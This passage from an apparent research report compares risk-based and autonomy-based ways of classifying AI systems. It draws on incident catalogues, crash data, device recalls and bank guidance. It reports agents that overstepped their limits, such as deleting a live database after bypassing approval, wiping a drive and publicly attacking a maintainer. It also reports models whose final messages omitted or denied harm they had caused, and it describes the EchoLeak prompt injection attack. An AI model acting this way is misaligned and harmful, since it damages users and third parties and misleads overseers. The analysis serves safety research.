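The collections also differ in language. Much of the AI Incident Database comes from English-language reporting, and AI Incident Database (2026) stresses the importance of other sources for recording scams, which often exploit a person or institution that local people trust. About two-thirds of RiskNet's incident reports come from one commercial collection of Chinese news, which its supplier had already limited to negative stories about AI. Another 30% are in English. Differences between RiskNet and the MIT tracker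 may therefore reflect their sources as much as their methods.

The most serious gap in incident collections is harm that the victim never notices. People who lose money to a scam usually find out, but a qualified applicant screened out by hiring software may receive only a rejection email. The case enters a collection only if the applicant learns that the employer used AI, suspects a mistake and interests a journalist or a lawyer. Even then, one rejection rarely proves discrimination, which may become visible only when someone compares thousands of decisions.

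Outsiders revealed 456 (95%) of the 480 incidents that Mumtaz and colleagues studied, and internal monitoring revealed the other 24. Companies may well find and fix many other problems without telling anyone, so the figure only describes how incidents become public. But it does suggest that harms outsiders can't see are unlikely to enter the database. Damage that builds up over months or years is also likely to be missing because, as Li and colleagues point out, both of their sources define an incident as a single event.

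Companies' disclosures would not fill these gaps evenly. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents, covering 22 of the 24 risk types in MIT's taxonomy, to the risk reports that companies file for American investors. The filings disclosed the relevant risk type for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the supply of reliable information. The Act's serious-incident reports will not help the public collections much either, because they go to the authorities and not to the public.

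These biases favour different schemes. Rejections that go unseen make hiring and credit systems look safer than they are, which understates the value of the high-risk tier. Mistaken arrests after a facial recognition match make dramatic stories, which could overstate the tier's value. Scams are visible and newsworthy, so the tier's share of incidents is probably too low compared with that of scams, but nobody has measured by how much.

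### Estimating the lift of the high-risk tier

The MIT tracker and the European Commission's review give rough figures for the high-risk tier's share of incidents. Only two estimates can stand in for its share of exposure. In 2021, the European Commission estimated that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. Among the German startups it could classify, the appliedAI Institute put 25.4% in the high-risk tier. The table shows the lift, which is each incident figure divided by each exposure estimate.

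| High-risk share of incidents | If 5% of systems are high-risk | If 15% are | If 25.4% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission's review, at most 20% | 4.0 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| MIT tracker, current version, 26% | 5.2 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| MIT tracker, earlier version, 35% | 7.0 | 2.3 | 1.4 |

The results range from slightly worse than a random draw to seven times better. The exposure figures cause more of this spread than the incident figures do, and neither measures what the formula requires. The 2021 estimate was a forecast about a draft law. The appliedAI Institute's share would probably be lower if it covered all 2,451 uses in the data rather than only each startup's riskiest product. It also counts companies rather than customers, so a product with ten users has the same weight as one with ten million. The incidents come from around the world.

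Excluding misuse would change the result again. In the earlier version of the MIT tracker, 35% of incidents involved malicious actors and 35% were high-risk. If the two groups did not overlap, high-risk systems would account for 54% of the remaining incidents (35 ÷ 65), and the lift in the last column would rise from 1.4 to 2.1. No calculation is possible for the prohibited tier with the startup data, because the appliedAI Institute found no banned systems among the startups.

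The missing figure is the number of systems in each tier, or preferably the number of decisions they make, in the countries and years that the incidents come from. Part of it may become available after December 2027, when providers will have to enter Annex III systems in an EU database. The database will show how many of these systems are on the market, but not how often people use them. It also will not count the ordinary systems outside the tier, which are needed for comparison.

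The MIT tracker also lets users filter incidents by AI Act tier and severity of harm, so researchers could check without exposure data whether incidents in the high-risk tier tend to be more severe than the rest. However, the same language model assigns both labels from the same reports. If it tends to label incidents high-risk because the harm was severe, the two labels will be correlated whether or not the Act's list of uses identifies dangerous systems. A fair test would need one group of people to judge the tier from a description of the product alone, and another to judge the harm without knowing the tier.

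## Incident collections sorted by autonomy and mechanism

The general collections rarely record a system's architecture, so researchers have begun to build separate catalogues of agent failures. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) labels 487 public records by autonomy level, among other properties. In its main group of 336 records, harm occurred in 8% of those involving assistants, 8% for agents that need approval, 24% for semi-autonomous agents and 54% for fully autonomous ones.

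Kumar and colleagues warn against taking the figures to mean that a fully autonomous agent is more than six times as likely to cause harm as an assistant. In their data, most of the difference reflects how the events became public.

### What the registry includes

Kumar and colleagues collected events that involve a generative AI system or an autonomous physical machine, and also at least one mechanism specific to agents, such as tool use, retrieval or delegated authority. They searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and 5 September 2026. Each record has a link to a source and a supporting quotation. A malware campaign with many victims and a single researcher's demonstration each count as one record.

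The registry leaves out deepfakes, audits of biased output, and non-generative systems that rank people or decide who is eligible for something. The last exclusion removes many of the hiring and credit tools that Annex III of the EU AI Act covers, so researchers cannot use the registry to compare use-based tiers with architecture-based ones.

The autonomy label describes how independently the agent acted during the incident, regardless of how it was marketed. An assistant responds to a user's request, and an approval-gated agent asks for confirmation before a consequential step. A semi-autonomous agent takes several consequential steps alone within a task that a user has set. A fully autonomous agent keeps running without anyone checking its actions in real time. These labels are less useful for prediction, because a company has to assign a risk tier before any incident occurs. If an agent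 bypassed its approval step and deleted a database, someone classifying the incident could reasonably call it semi-autonomous, even though its assigned tier would have been based on the assumption that a person approved each deletion.

The main group contains only records in which a generative system itself acted. It excludes 36 records in which a person acted on an AI system's output, and 31 of those (86%) involved realised harm. A plain chatbot causes harm mostly through people who act on its output, so the exclusion probably makes the least autonomous systems look safer than they are.

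### Why harm appears to rise with autonomy

Kumar and colleagues sort the records into four classes by how each event came to light. "In the wild" covers attacks and attempted attacks in actual use, and "safety failure" covers events with no attacker. "Responsible disclosure" covers weaknesses reported in released products, and "research demonstration" covers tests led by researchers. The first two classes contain events from the field, while the other two come mostly from research. In the full catalogue, 179 of the 202 field events involved realised harm, compared with 5 of the 285 events in the other two classes.

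The next table combines the classes in this way for the main group.

| Autonomy level | Records | From the field | Share from the field | Share with realised harm | Harm among field records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 7 | 8% | 8% | 6 of 7 |
| Approval-gated | 25 | 2 | 8% | 8% | 2 of 2 |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 52 | 31% | 24% | 40 of 52 |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 33 | 56% | 54% | 30 of 33 |

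Across autonomy levels, the share of records that come from actual use rises almost in step with the share that involve harm. Among records from actual use alone, harm is common at every level and does not rise steadily with autonomy. Most records about assistants describe weaknesses that researchers found before any known harm, while most records about fully autonomous agents describe problems in actual use.

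Direct standardisation can adjust for this by giving every autonomy level the same mix of disclosure classes. In the main group, 56 of the 336 records are in the wild and 38 are safety failures. Among semi-autonomous agents, harm occurred in 24 of 35 in-the-wild records, 16 of 17 safety failures and none of the research records. Their adjusted share of records with harm is therefore (56 × 24/35 + 38 × 16/17) ÷ 336, or 22%. The same calculation gives 23% for assistants, 28% for approval-gated agents and 32% for fully autonomous agents. About six percentage points of the fully autonomous figure come from two research records that involved real harm, and the approval-gated figure is based on only two field records.

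Kumar and colleagues' own standardised figures, in order of increasing autonomy, are 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%. They are higher because they cover the full catalogue, in which 41% of records come from the field, compared with 28% in the main group, but they don't show a steep rise either.

None of this proves that autonomy is harmless. If autonomous agents cause more harm in use, more of their records will come from the field, and standardisation will remove that effect along with the bias. The same pattern would appear if security researchers preferred to test assistants. The registry can't separate these explanations because it has no count of agents in use and no matched pairs of systems that differ only in autonomy.

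The overall share of records with realised harm also depends heavily on their sources. The independent research site Embrace The Red is the first source for 75 records in the main group, none of which involved realised harm. The share rises from 24% to 31% without those records, and to 40% without the ten most common sources.

Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells agent-security products, a conflict of interest that could have affected which events they collected and how they labelled them. They nevertheless warn against the most alarming reading of their data, which goes against that interest. They do not report how well independent coders agree, because the second reviewer could see the first curator's labels.

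### Failures with no attacker

In 92 of the registry's 487 records, nobody was attacking the system, and 87 of those involved realised harm. Agents ran destructive commands or published things nobody had told them to publish. Almost half of the 92 records concern physical machines that don't use generative AI. The main group has 38 failures without an attacker, 34 of which involved realised harm.

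Security tests often miss failures that involve no attacker. Kumar and colleagues examined InjecAgent, a benchmark with 1,054 cases, and found that every case relies on an instruction planted by an attacker. An agent could resist all of these instructions and still delete the wrong folder during routine work.

In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast in their catalogue of 199 agent incidents. Prompt injection accounted for 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on released products, but only 2 of the 72 incidents that caused harm in actual use. Of those 72 incidents, 62 involved no attacker. Language models assigned most of the labels, but when another model relabelled the 72 incidents without seeing the first results, it agreed in 66 cases on whether there was an attacker.

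In the registry's main group, 34 of the 78 field records with harm (44%) had no attacker, compared with 86% in the Texas A&M catalogue. Different inclusion rules probably explain much of the gap. Wang, Alam and colleagues exclude agents whose owners are malicious, and they count attack campaigns from threat reports separately. The two catalogues also draw on many of the same kinds of public report, so they are not independent samples. Both support the narrower conclusion that demonstrations of attacks are a poor guide to how agents fail in use.

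The most common causes of harm in the Texas A&M catalogue concern what an agent could reach and what it could do without permission. In 23 of the 72 incidents, the agent acted on the wrong file, system, recipient or amount. In another 21, it took a high-impact action that should have required confirmation or had a limit. In any sector, an engineer could address both problems by restricting the agent's permissions.

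But knowing what a system is used for would also help predict its failure mode. Across all 199 incidents, 21 of the 25 wrong-target failures involved coding agents. Coding agents often have direct command-line access, so it's unclear from this figure whether the type of work or the access matters more.

Wang, Alam and colleagues labelled incidents and also tested their causes. Their software, a team of AI agents, built 108 offline replications of 96 incidents. Nearly all had a control version that lacked only the hazard blamed in the original report. For example, one replication was based on a 2025 incident in which Replit's coding agent deleted a live database. The agent's tests used the live database in the version with the hazard and a temporary one in the control. Across all the replications, five current models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and in at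 most 1% of control runs.

The category of cause only weakly predicted how often a failure recurred. It explained 18% of the variation in harm rates, while differences between individual replications explained 75% and differences between models explained 2%. Two agents with the same permissions and the same type of weakness can therefore differ greatly in risk because of a detail of their surroundings, such as which database a test uses. An autonomy level or a list of capabilities would not normally include that detail.

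These replications also provide some evidence about human approval, which few of the earlier experiments varied. In a subset of the replications, a simulated user had to confirm the agent's actions, and none of the five models caused harm in 27 runs each. But the simulated user approved only actions that the task required, while a real person may approve actions without reading them. One model also completed a smaller share of its tasks with confirmation (7 of 27, or 26%) than without any defence (94 of 234, or 40%).

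### Twelve failure modes at two levels of autonomy

A second approach compares the kinds of failure at each autonomy level instead of the amount of harm, which avoids the need for exposure data. Wang, Zhu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University did this in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), using 695 incidents from AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database.

This collection's definition of agents is broad enough to include chatbots, voice assistants and Tesla's Autopilot. In the 453 low-autonomy incidents, the user was involved in each contribution the system made. In the 242 high-autonomy incidents, the system led the work while the user delegated, approved or watched. An agent that needs a user's approval to act can therefore count as highly autonomous here but ranks near the bottom of the registry's scale, so merging the two sets of figures would be misleading.

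Two coders independently labelled 139 of the incidents and reached a kappa of 0.95 on autonomy. Participants in CSET's 2021 experiment had found autonomy one of the hardest properties to rate, but the Carnegie Mellon coders had only two levels, read the source reports, and had written the definitions themselves. Their result shows that experts can apply a coarse autonomy label reliably, but not that a company's staff would agree on a five-level scale.

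Wang, Zhu and colleagues derived twelve failure modes from the incidents. The table shows how common each was at the two levels, calculated from their counts. An incident can involve several modes.

| Failure mode | Low autonomy (of 453) | High autonomy (of 242) |
|---|---|---|
| The user doesn't know that it is an AI, or what role it has | 14% | 10% |
| The source of information is unclear | 41% | 17% |
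| The user can't see what the agent is doing | 4% | 8% |
| The user can't easily pause, redirect or limit it | 10% | 15% |
| It goes beyond what the user asked | 38% | 38% |
| Nobody notices an error before it has further effects | 25% | 16% |
| The failure is visible, but too late to stop | 1% | 22% |
| An attempt to stop it or hand over to a person fails | 6% | 7% |
| Nobody can undo or properly repair the harm | 5% | 8% |
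| Its behaviour drifts over repeated use | 9% | 5% |
| Old permissions carry over into new activities | 4% | 12% |
| The user becomes unhealthily dependent on it | 11% | 2% |

All twelve failure modes occur at both levels of autonomy. The most common mode, going beyond the user's request, makes up the same share of incidents at each level. The clearest difference is in failures that people see too late to stop, which account for 22% of high-autonomy incidents and 1% of low-autonomy ones. Part of that difference follows from the definitions, since a system counts as highly autonomous when it acts between the points where a person is involved.

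Dependence shows the opposite pattern, with 49 of its 54 incidents at low autonomy. In the best-known cases, people became attached to companion chatbots, which can happen even when the chatbot has no tools or independence. Knowing that a product is meant for companionship would probably help predict this failure more than knowing any of its permissions.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues draw no conclusions from the size of these differences, because the collection includes only incidents that became public. They focus more on how the same mode changes as autonomy rises. When a system with low autonomy goes beyond the user's request, for example, the unwanted result is often confined to a single output. A student asked Playground AI, an image generator, to make her headshot look more professional, and it lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes. The result was offensive, but she could see the picture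 and decide not to use it.

At high autonomy, the agent may act in the outside world before the user sees any result. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. In another case, a volunteer software maintainer rejected a contribution from a coding agent because AI had generated it. The agent then looked up the maintainer, who was not its user, and published a post accusing him of discriminatory gatekeeping.

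Harm that nobody can repair similarly changes with autonomy. At low autonomy, it is typically a false statement that keeps returning. Microsoft Copilot described a German journalist as the perpetrator of crimes he had reported on, and the correction lasted only three days, though someone could in principle still have fixed the output. At high autonomy, the action itself may destroy what a repair would need. Google's Antigravity agent was supposed to clear one project's temporary files but deleted a whole drive with a command that bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed. Another agent, while exploring a gym's booking system, removed a stranger from a waiting list and could not restore the person's place.

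These cases support the idea that autonomy affects the form of a failure, how far it spreads and whether anyone can reverse it. But harm involving low-autonomy systems can also be irreversible. In one of the dependence cases, a 14-year-old died by suicide after months of attachment to a Character.AI companion.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues also argue that the same model can fail differently on the same task depending on how a company deploys it. The earlier experiments that ran one model with and without tools are better evidence for this, because the incidents at the two autonomy levels involve different products and tasks. The corpus also covers 2016 to 2026, and most of the high-autonomy incidents are recent, so some differences between the levels may reflect newer models or changes in what journalists report.

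The finding that high autonomy produces no new failure modes is also partly a result of the method. Two-thirds of the incidents used to develop the categories involved low autonomy, and a collection with more autonomous agents might have led to different categories. The search also missed an estimated 230 relevant cases, based on a random sample of 280 records it had not selected, of which 23 qualified. All 23 fitted the existing modes.

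Highly autonomous agents account for 35% of the incidents, but nobody knows their share of the agents in use. The lift of a high-autonomy tier would be 7 if that share were 5%, but only 0.7 if it were 50%.

### What incident reports leave out

Most architecture-based schemes use more detailed information than an autonomy level, and incident reports seldom include it. The registry lists tool access as "unknown" in all 487 records. The sources for 390 records don't indicate whether any safeguard worked. Kumar and colleagues also had too little information to analyse agents' authority or whether their actions were reversible. As a result, nobody can use the registry to test whether the TrustX rubric's scores for these two properties predict harm.

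Wang, Zhu and colleagues list similar gaps in the two general collections they used. Neither routinely records how many actions came between the last human input and the harm, whether there was an approval step, or whether anyone could undo the result. The AI Incident Database offers an optional set of labels that includes autonomy, but according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), nobody has applied any of its label sets to the whole database.

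Official reports may not fill the gap. Sidhu and colleagues compared reporting templates from the European Commission, the OECD and CSET. The European Commission's draft template identifies the product by its number in the EU database and its software version. CSET's proposal requests technical documents such as model cards, which describe a model's training and limitations. They describe only the OECD's template as covering the system's autonomy and whether several AI systems interacted. If the European template doesn't change, researchers with access to the reports can more easily sort incidents by the product's registered purpose than by its autonomy at the time.

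Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose what reports should contain instead. They want three kinds of information:

- activity logs, which show the instructions, the outside material the agent read, its written reasoning and its actions, with private details removed where necessary
- system documentation, including the exact model and version and the settings it ran with
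- tool information, including what each tool let the agent do, what data it could reach and what credentials it required

They also want companies to keep fuller records for investigators, such as whose credentials the agent used and the state of each tool before and after the incident. These records would show, for example, whether an agent had its own restricted account or an engineer's full access, as in an Amazon outage involving the company's Kiro coding agent.

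Ezell and colleagues illustrate the need for logs with EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. Hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Public accounts describe the attack but not why it worked. The model may have failed to recognise the instructions as hostile, or recognised them and complied anyway. The software around it also failed to filter the email and the reply, for reasons Microsoft has not disclosed. Each explanation calls for a different fix, and an investigator would need the logs to tell which explanation is right.

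The Texas A&M replications show how much this missing detail matters. Current models did not reproduce the harm in 51 of the 108 replications at first, and 11 of those needed a product detail that the reports had omitted, such as whether the chat window loads images automatically. An agent's own account can't replace a log, because in 77 of the 136 runs in which Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm, its final message omitted or denied the harm. News stories can be wrong too. Wang, Alam and colleagues corrected 76 of their 253 original records after checking better sources. One headline blamed an AI agent for deleting a Swedish television series, but the broadcaster's own investigation attributed the deletion to human error.

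Logs contain private messages and trade secrets and are expensive to store, so companies have reasons not to keep or publish all of them. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some business customers could arrange for no storage at all. If a harm was discovered after two months, the evidence might already be gone. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer for agents with access to sensitive tools, such as accounts that can make purchases.

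With more detailed reports, researchers could sort incidents by permissions, approval steps and reversibility as easily as by sector, but they would still need exposure data to calculate rates of harm.

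## What regulators' records show for vehicles, medical devices and banks

Unlike the incident collections, some regulators' records include reports that companies must file by law and, in a few cases, a measure of how much people use the systems. These regulators classify by application domain first, since a road safety agency handles cars and a bank supervisor handles loan models. Some then sort the systems in their domain by technical properties, so their records could show what the technical sorting adds.

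### Levels of driving automation

SAE, an American engineering society, publishes a scale of driving automation from level 0 (none) to level 5 (full). At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but a person must watch the road at all times and be ready to take over. At levels 3 to 5, an automated driving system does all the driving under the conditions its engineers designed it for. A level 3 system may still prompt a driver to take over. A level 4 system does not need a driver within those conditions, and a level 5 system would not be limited to particular conditions.

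The levels of driving automation, unlike the autonomy scales for software agents, affect what companies must report. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required crash reports from named manufacturers and operators since 2021. Its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* separates level 2 driver assistance from automated driving at levels 3 to 5. The rules for the two groups differ, except that for both, a crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, even if the system switched off just before impact.

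| | Driver assistance (level 2) | Automated driving (levels 3 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Who drives | A person, with help | The system, within its design conditions |
| Crashes that companies must report | Those that kill someone, send someone to hospital, set off an airbag or hit a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian | All of these, plus crashes that lead to a tow or cause enough property damage |
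| How the company learns of a crash | Often from the owner, if at all | Usually from the car's own data, soon afterwards |

NHTSA applies its stricter reporting criteria to automated driving because it is more automated. As with the EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents, the regulator will receive more reports about the tier it worries about most, even if that tier is no more dangerous.

### Why the crash counts are not comparable

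NHTSA's current files cover 16 June 2025 to 15 May 2026. Comparing crash reports for automated cars with those for cars with driver assistance could be very misleading, as an invented example shows. Suppose two fleets drive the same distance and each has 100 crashes, 60 of which cause only property damage. The company with automated cars reports all 100. The company with driver assistance has to report only the other 40, and it learns of only half of those, so it reports 20. The automated fleet appears five times as dangerous, although the two fleets have identical crash records.

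The same reports could also make automated driving look safer if a researcher compared severity instead of counts. Hospital cases account for 10 of the 100 reports on automated driving (10%). If the other company hears about 5 of its 10 hospital cases, they account for 5 of its 20 reports (25%).

Restricting the comparison to crashes that both groups must report, such as those that set off an airbag, would solve only part of the problem. Manufacturers would still miss some crashes involving privately owned cars. The files also contain no mileage, because companies do not have to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel. Millions of cars have level 2 systems, so driver assistance could easily have more crashes in total but fewer per mile. NHTSA therefore warns that its counts are not adjusted for exposure.

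The files also show that a technical category can be hard to apply even for people with full access to the system. Under earlier versions of the order, some companies reported level 2 systems as automated driving, and others reported automated driving as level 2. NHTSA is still working with them to correct the records. These manufacturers and operators were classifying their own vehicles on a scale their industry wrote, and they only had to choose between two categories.

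Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three pieces of information confidential: the automation software version, the written account of the crash, and whether the car was operating within its design conditions. Researchers would most need these facts to find out why a system failed. In a May 2026 notice, NHTSA sought a three-year renewal of its approval to collect the reports.

### Waymo's crashes per mile

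Waymo, whose driverless taxis operate at level 4, publishes the mileage that the federal files lack. By the end of June 2026, it had recorded about 271 million miles with no human driver: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta.

Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of who was at fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It reports 841 fewer crashes with injuries, a reduction of 82%. Dividing 841 by 0.82 gives about 1,026 expected crashes, so Waymo's cars must have had about 185. The table applies the same calculation to the other outcomes.

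| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | About 1,026 | About 185 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | About 435 | About 78 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | 95% |

Waymo's injury rate was therefore about 0.7 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.8 for human drivers. The last row is less precise because it depends on about three crashes. If such crashes happen independently, and allowing only for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

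These figures make it possible to calculate lift from real exposure data. Human drivers account for nearly all the miles in these cities, so their crash rate is close to the overall rate. If a top tier contained only Waymo's cars because they have no human driver, its lift for crashes with injuries would be about 0.18, meaning that these cars have such crashes at about 18% of the overall rate per mile. A higher level of autonomy therefore doesn't necessarily mean more harm per mile.

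Waymo produced the analysis and has an interest in the result. However, it must report its crashes to NHTSA, which makes it harder to leave any out, and the underlying research, some of it done with the reinsurer Swiss Re, has been peer reviewed (Quartz, 2026). The comparison with human drivers is more debatable because it depends on the choice of drivers, roads and crashes.

An independent study also found a lower crash rate, though by a smaller margin. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports the study, by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund. The institute compared about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024 with roughly 222 billion miles of human driving in the same four markets. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile. Those include crashes without injuries,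 and the study covers earlier years, so the figure does not contradict Waymo's 82%.

In Austin, however, the institute found a higher crash rate for Waymo than for human drivers. Waymo's cars were at the same autonomy level in all four markets, so the level cannot explain the difference. Possible explanations include local roads, an early version of the service in Austin, or chance if the cars had driven few miles there.

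An average over several cities can hide a result like this. Austin accounted for only about 8% of Waymo's miles to June 2026. If human drivers had the same injury rate in every city, Waymo could have matched that rate in Austin, reduced injuries by 89% elsewhere and still reported an overall reduction of 82%. This example is hypothetical, and Waymo's cars may well have outperformed human drivers in Austin by then, but a city's regulator would need the local rate.

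The comparison also does not show that autonomy itself makes cars safer. Waymo removed the driver only after years of testing, on roads it had mapped in advance, and it needed permission from regulators. Less reliable systems still have a person at the wheel or never reach the public. The comparison does not show that level 4 is safer than level 2 either, because the human benchmark mixes cars with and without driver assistance, and nobody reports the miles driven with level 2 systems switched on.

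### The freeway suspension

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. According to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the department found that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly driven into construction zones. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, adds that one car tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic. Waymo then stopped all freeway driving, including in other states. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, reports that the company had allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas. This was Waymo's second such pause of the year.

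The suspension is compatible with Waymo's good record per mile because the two concern different roads. In the March 2026 version of its analysis, Waymo used human crash rates for surface streets, which exclude freeways. A low crash rate on those streets is weak evidence about how the same car handles lane closures at freeway speed.

Crash counts leave out a car that enters a construction zone without hitting anyone, though a worker could easily have died. Serious crashes are also rare. On the roads in Waymo's comparison, human drivers would have about one crash with a serious injury or death every 4.7 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive about 14 million miles without one before anyone could be 95% confident that its rate was lower. A regulator who sees cars repeatedly make the same dangerous mistake has good reason to act before then.

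The department's remedy does not fit neatly into classification by architecture or by application domain. A freeway trip has the same purpose as a trip on city streets, and the car has the same sensors, software and autonomy level, but the operating conditions differ. Engineers call the conditions a system can handle its operational design domain, which may include road types, speeds and weather. A tier for "passenger transport" or "level 4" would have put both trips in the same category.

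A software agent might similarly be reliable when it edits files in a test environment but unreliable when it works on a live system with unusual settings. Few of the architecture-based rubrics cover the conditions the developer has tested, although some cover the systems an agent can reach.

### Medical devices and recalls

Medical regulators classify devices mainly by their intended use and the harm they could do. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has three classes. Class I includes simple products such as elastic bandages, class II includes most AI software that helps doctors read scans, and class III includes life-sustaining implants such as pacemakers.

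EU law explicitly links the class of medical software to how much harm a mistake could do. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa. It moves to class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously damage a patient's health or lead to surgery, and to class III if it could cause death or irreversible damage. The class helps determine whether a device needs the independent check that makes its AI high-risk under the EU AI Act. For other devices, the class also depends on physical properties, such as whether the device enters the body and how long it stays there.

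These classes do little to distinguish AI devices in the United States from one another, because most of the devices are in class II. If 95% of devices shared a class, for example, the lift for that class could not exceed 1.05. Researchers have to look for other features that predict problems.

A 2025 study in *JAMA Health Forum* examined recalls of 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) were recalled a total of 182 times, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors. Recalls were more common among devices with no reported clinical validation (tests of how well a device performs on patients or their data). They were also more common among devices from publicly traded manufacturers, which made about 53% of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls, at least 1.7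 times their share of devices.

Neither feature describes what a device is for or how it is built. Clinical validation provides evidence that a device works, and manufacturers that skip it would probably discover more faults after launch. Most AI devices reach the American market by a route that requires similarity to an existing device but usually does not require a clinical trial. A regulator could ask about validation as easily as about intended use, so validation could plausibly be added to a scheme based on either architecture or application domain.

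The link with publicly traded companies is harder to interpret. Such companies may release products too early, but they probably also sell to more hospitals, and a fault is more likely to be found in software that reads a million scans than in software that reads a thousand. The study counts devices, not scans, so the lift per scan could be much lower than 1.7, or even below 1. Large companies may also have better systems for finding and reporting faults. A recall can be a simple software correction, so a manufacturer with many recalls might be more careful than one with none.

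### How American banks rank their models

Banks use statistical models to price loans, detect fraud and estimate losses. In April 2026, three federal regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on managing the risks of these models. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) describes a ranking based on both the models' technical properties and their use.

The technical part is inherent risk, which increases with a model's complexity and with the number and importance of its assumptions. Poor or limited data also affect it. The other part is materiality, which combines a model's purpose and its exposure. By exposure, the regulators mean how much the model's output matters to the bank's decisions, not how often the model runs. A bank might measure it by the size of the loan portfolio. A model's purpose is more important if it helps the bank meet regulatory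 requirements.

Suppose a bank uses a simple model to estimate defaults in a small trial and later applies it to all its mortgages. The model's inherent risk is much the same, but its materiality is far higher. The bank might only have to keep the trial version on a list and watch for changes in its use, while the mortgage version would need more rigorous testing and oversight. The regulators also warn that a sound, accurate model can be high-risk if staff misuse it.

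This resembles the earlier formula for expected harm, with inherent risk in place of the chance of failure and materiality in place of severity and scale. But the regulators give no weights or numerical thresholds, and they cite no data on how often models in different tiers fail. Each bank designs its own ranking. The guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it.

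### Generative and agentic AI in banks

Liu and colleagues' paper on the TrustX rubric states that both SR 26-2 and its 2011 predecessor, SR 11-7, explicitly exclude generative and agentic AI. This is true of SR 26-2. A footnote calls these models "novel and rapidly evolving" and places them outside the guidance's scope, but says the principles do apply to other AI models. The claim is doubtful for SR 11-7, which was issued long before banks had such systems. The paper also states that the two documents help "mandate" model risk management, but SR 26-2 expressly sets no enforceable standards.

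A technical property thus determines whether the guidance applies. The guidance covers a conventional credit-scoring model but not an agent that uses a language model to assess the same applicants, even though the purpose and the consequences for the applicants are the same. Regulators still expect banks to choose suitable controls for systems outside the guidance. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, says the regulators plan to ask for information about how banks use generative and agentic AI.

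In November, the same regulator published a framework for its examiners that is mainly about those systems. OCC (2026) suggests classifying them by the consequences of failure, the degree of human oversight and the "transfer of agency", which broadly means how much a bank lets a system decide and do. Technical sophistication is not the criterion. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents.

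The payment agent is dangerous because of its permissions, which are part of its architecture even if its software is primitive. Classifying by architecture is therefore not the same as ranking models by how advanced they are. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank might also consider whether an action is reversible, how it affects customers, how sensitive the data are and how much the system depends on others. The framework sets no new requirements. State regulators, who supervise about 79% of American banks, have similar material. Their umbrella group published examination questions and risk tiers in September, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

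Human oversight affects risk ratings more here than under the EU AI Act, so an American bank could reasonably rate an agent that only recommends loans as lower risk than one that approves them alone. The OCC also suggests that banks restrict autonomy more tightly where a failure would have worse consequences. If they do, a low incident rate for lending agents might reflect those restrictions, so it would not show that lending is a low-risk use.

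Banks are well placed to test their own tiers because two common practices described in SR 26-2 provide both parts of an error rate. A model inventory lists the models in use, and outcomes analysis compares their predictions with what happened. Suppose a bank has 400 models, with 40 in its top tier, and finds 25 serious errors in a year, 10 of them in that tier. The tier has 40% of the errors and 10% of the models, so its lift is 4. The bank could repeat the calculation separately for inherent risk and materiality to see which was more informative.

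The main difficulty would be that banks look harder for errors in their most important models. If reviewers found every error in the top tier but only half of those in lower tiers, the true total would be 40 errors and the lift would fall to 2.5. A bank could correct for this by testing a random sample of lower-tier models as thoroughly as top-tier ones.

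## Individual incidents classified both ways

An assessor cannot calculate lift from a single incident. If the incident is well documented, though, the assessor can work out which tier the system would have had before the event and whether that tier would have led anyone to find the fault in time.

The cases here were chosen to cover all four combinations of sensitive or ordinary use with simple or highly autonomous architecture, so the number of cases in each combination is not evidence of how common such incidents are.

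| | Simple architecture | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive use | Workday's hiring software | Waymo's cars on freeways |
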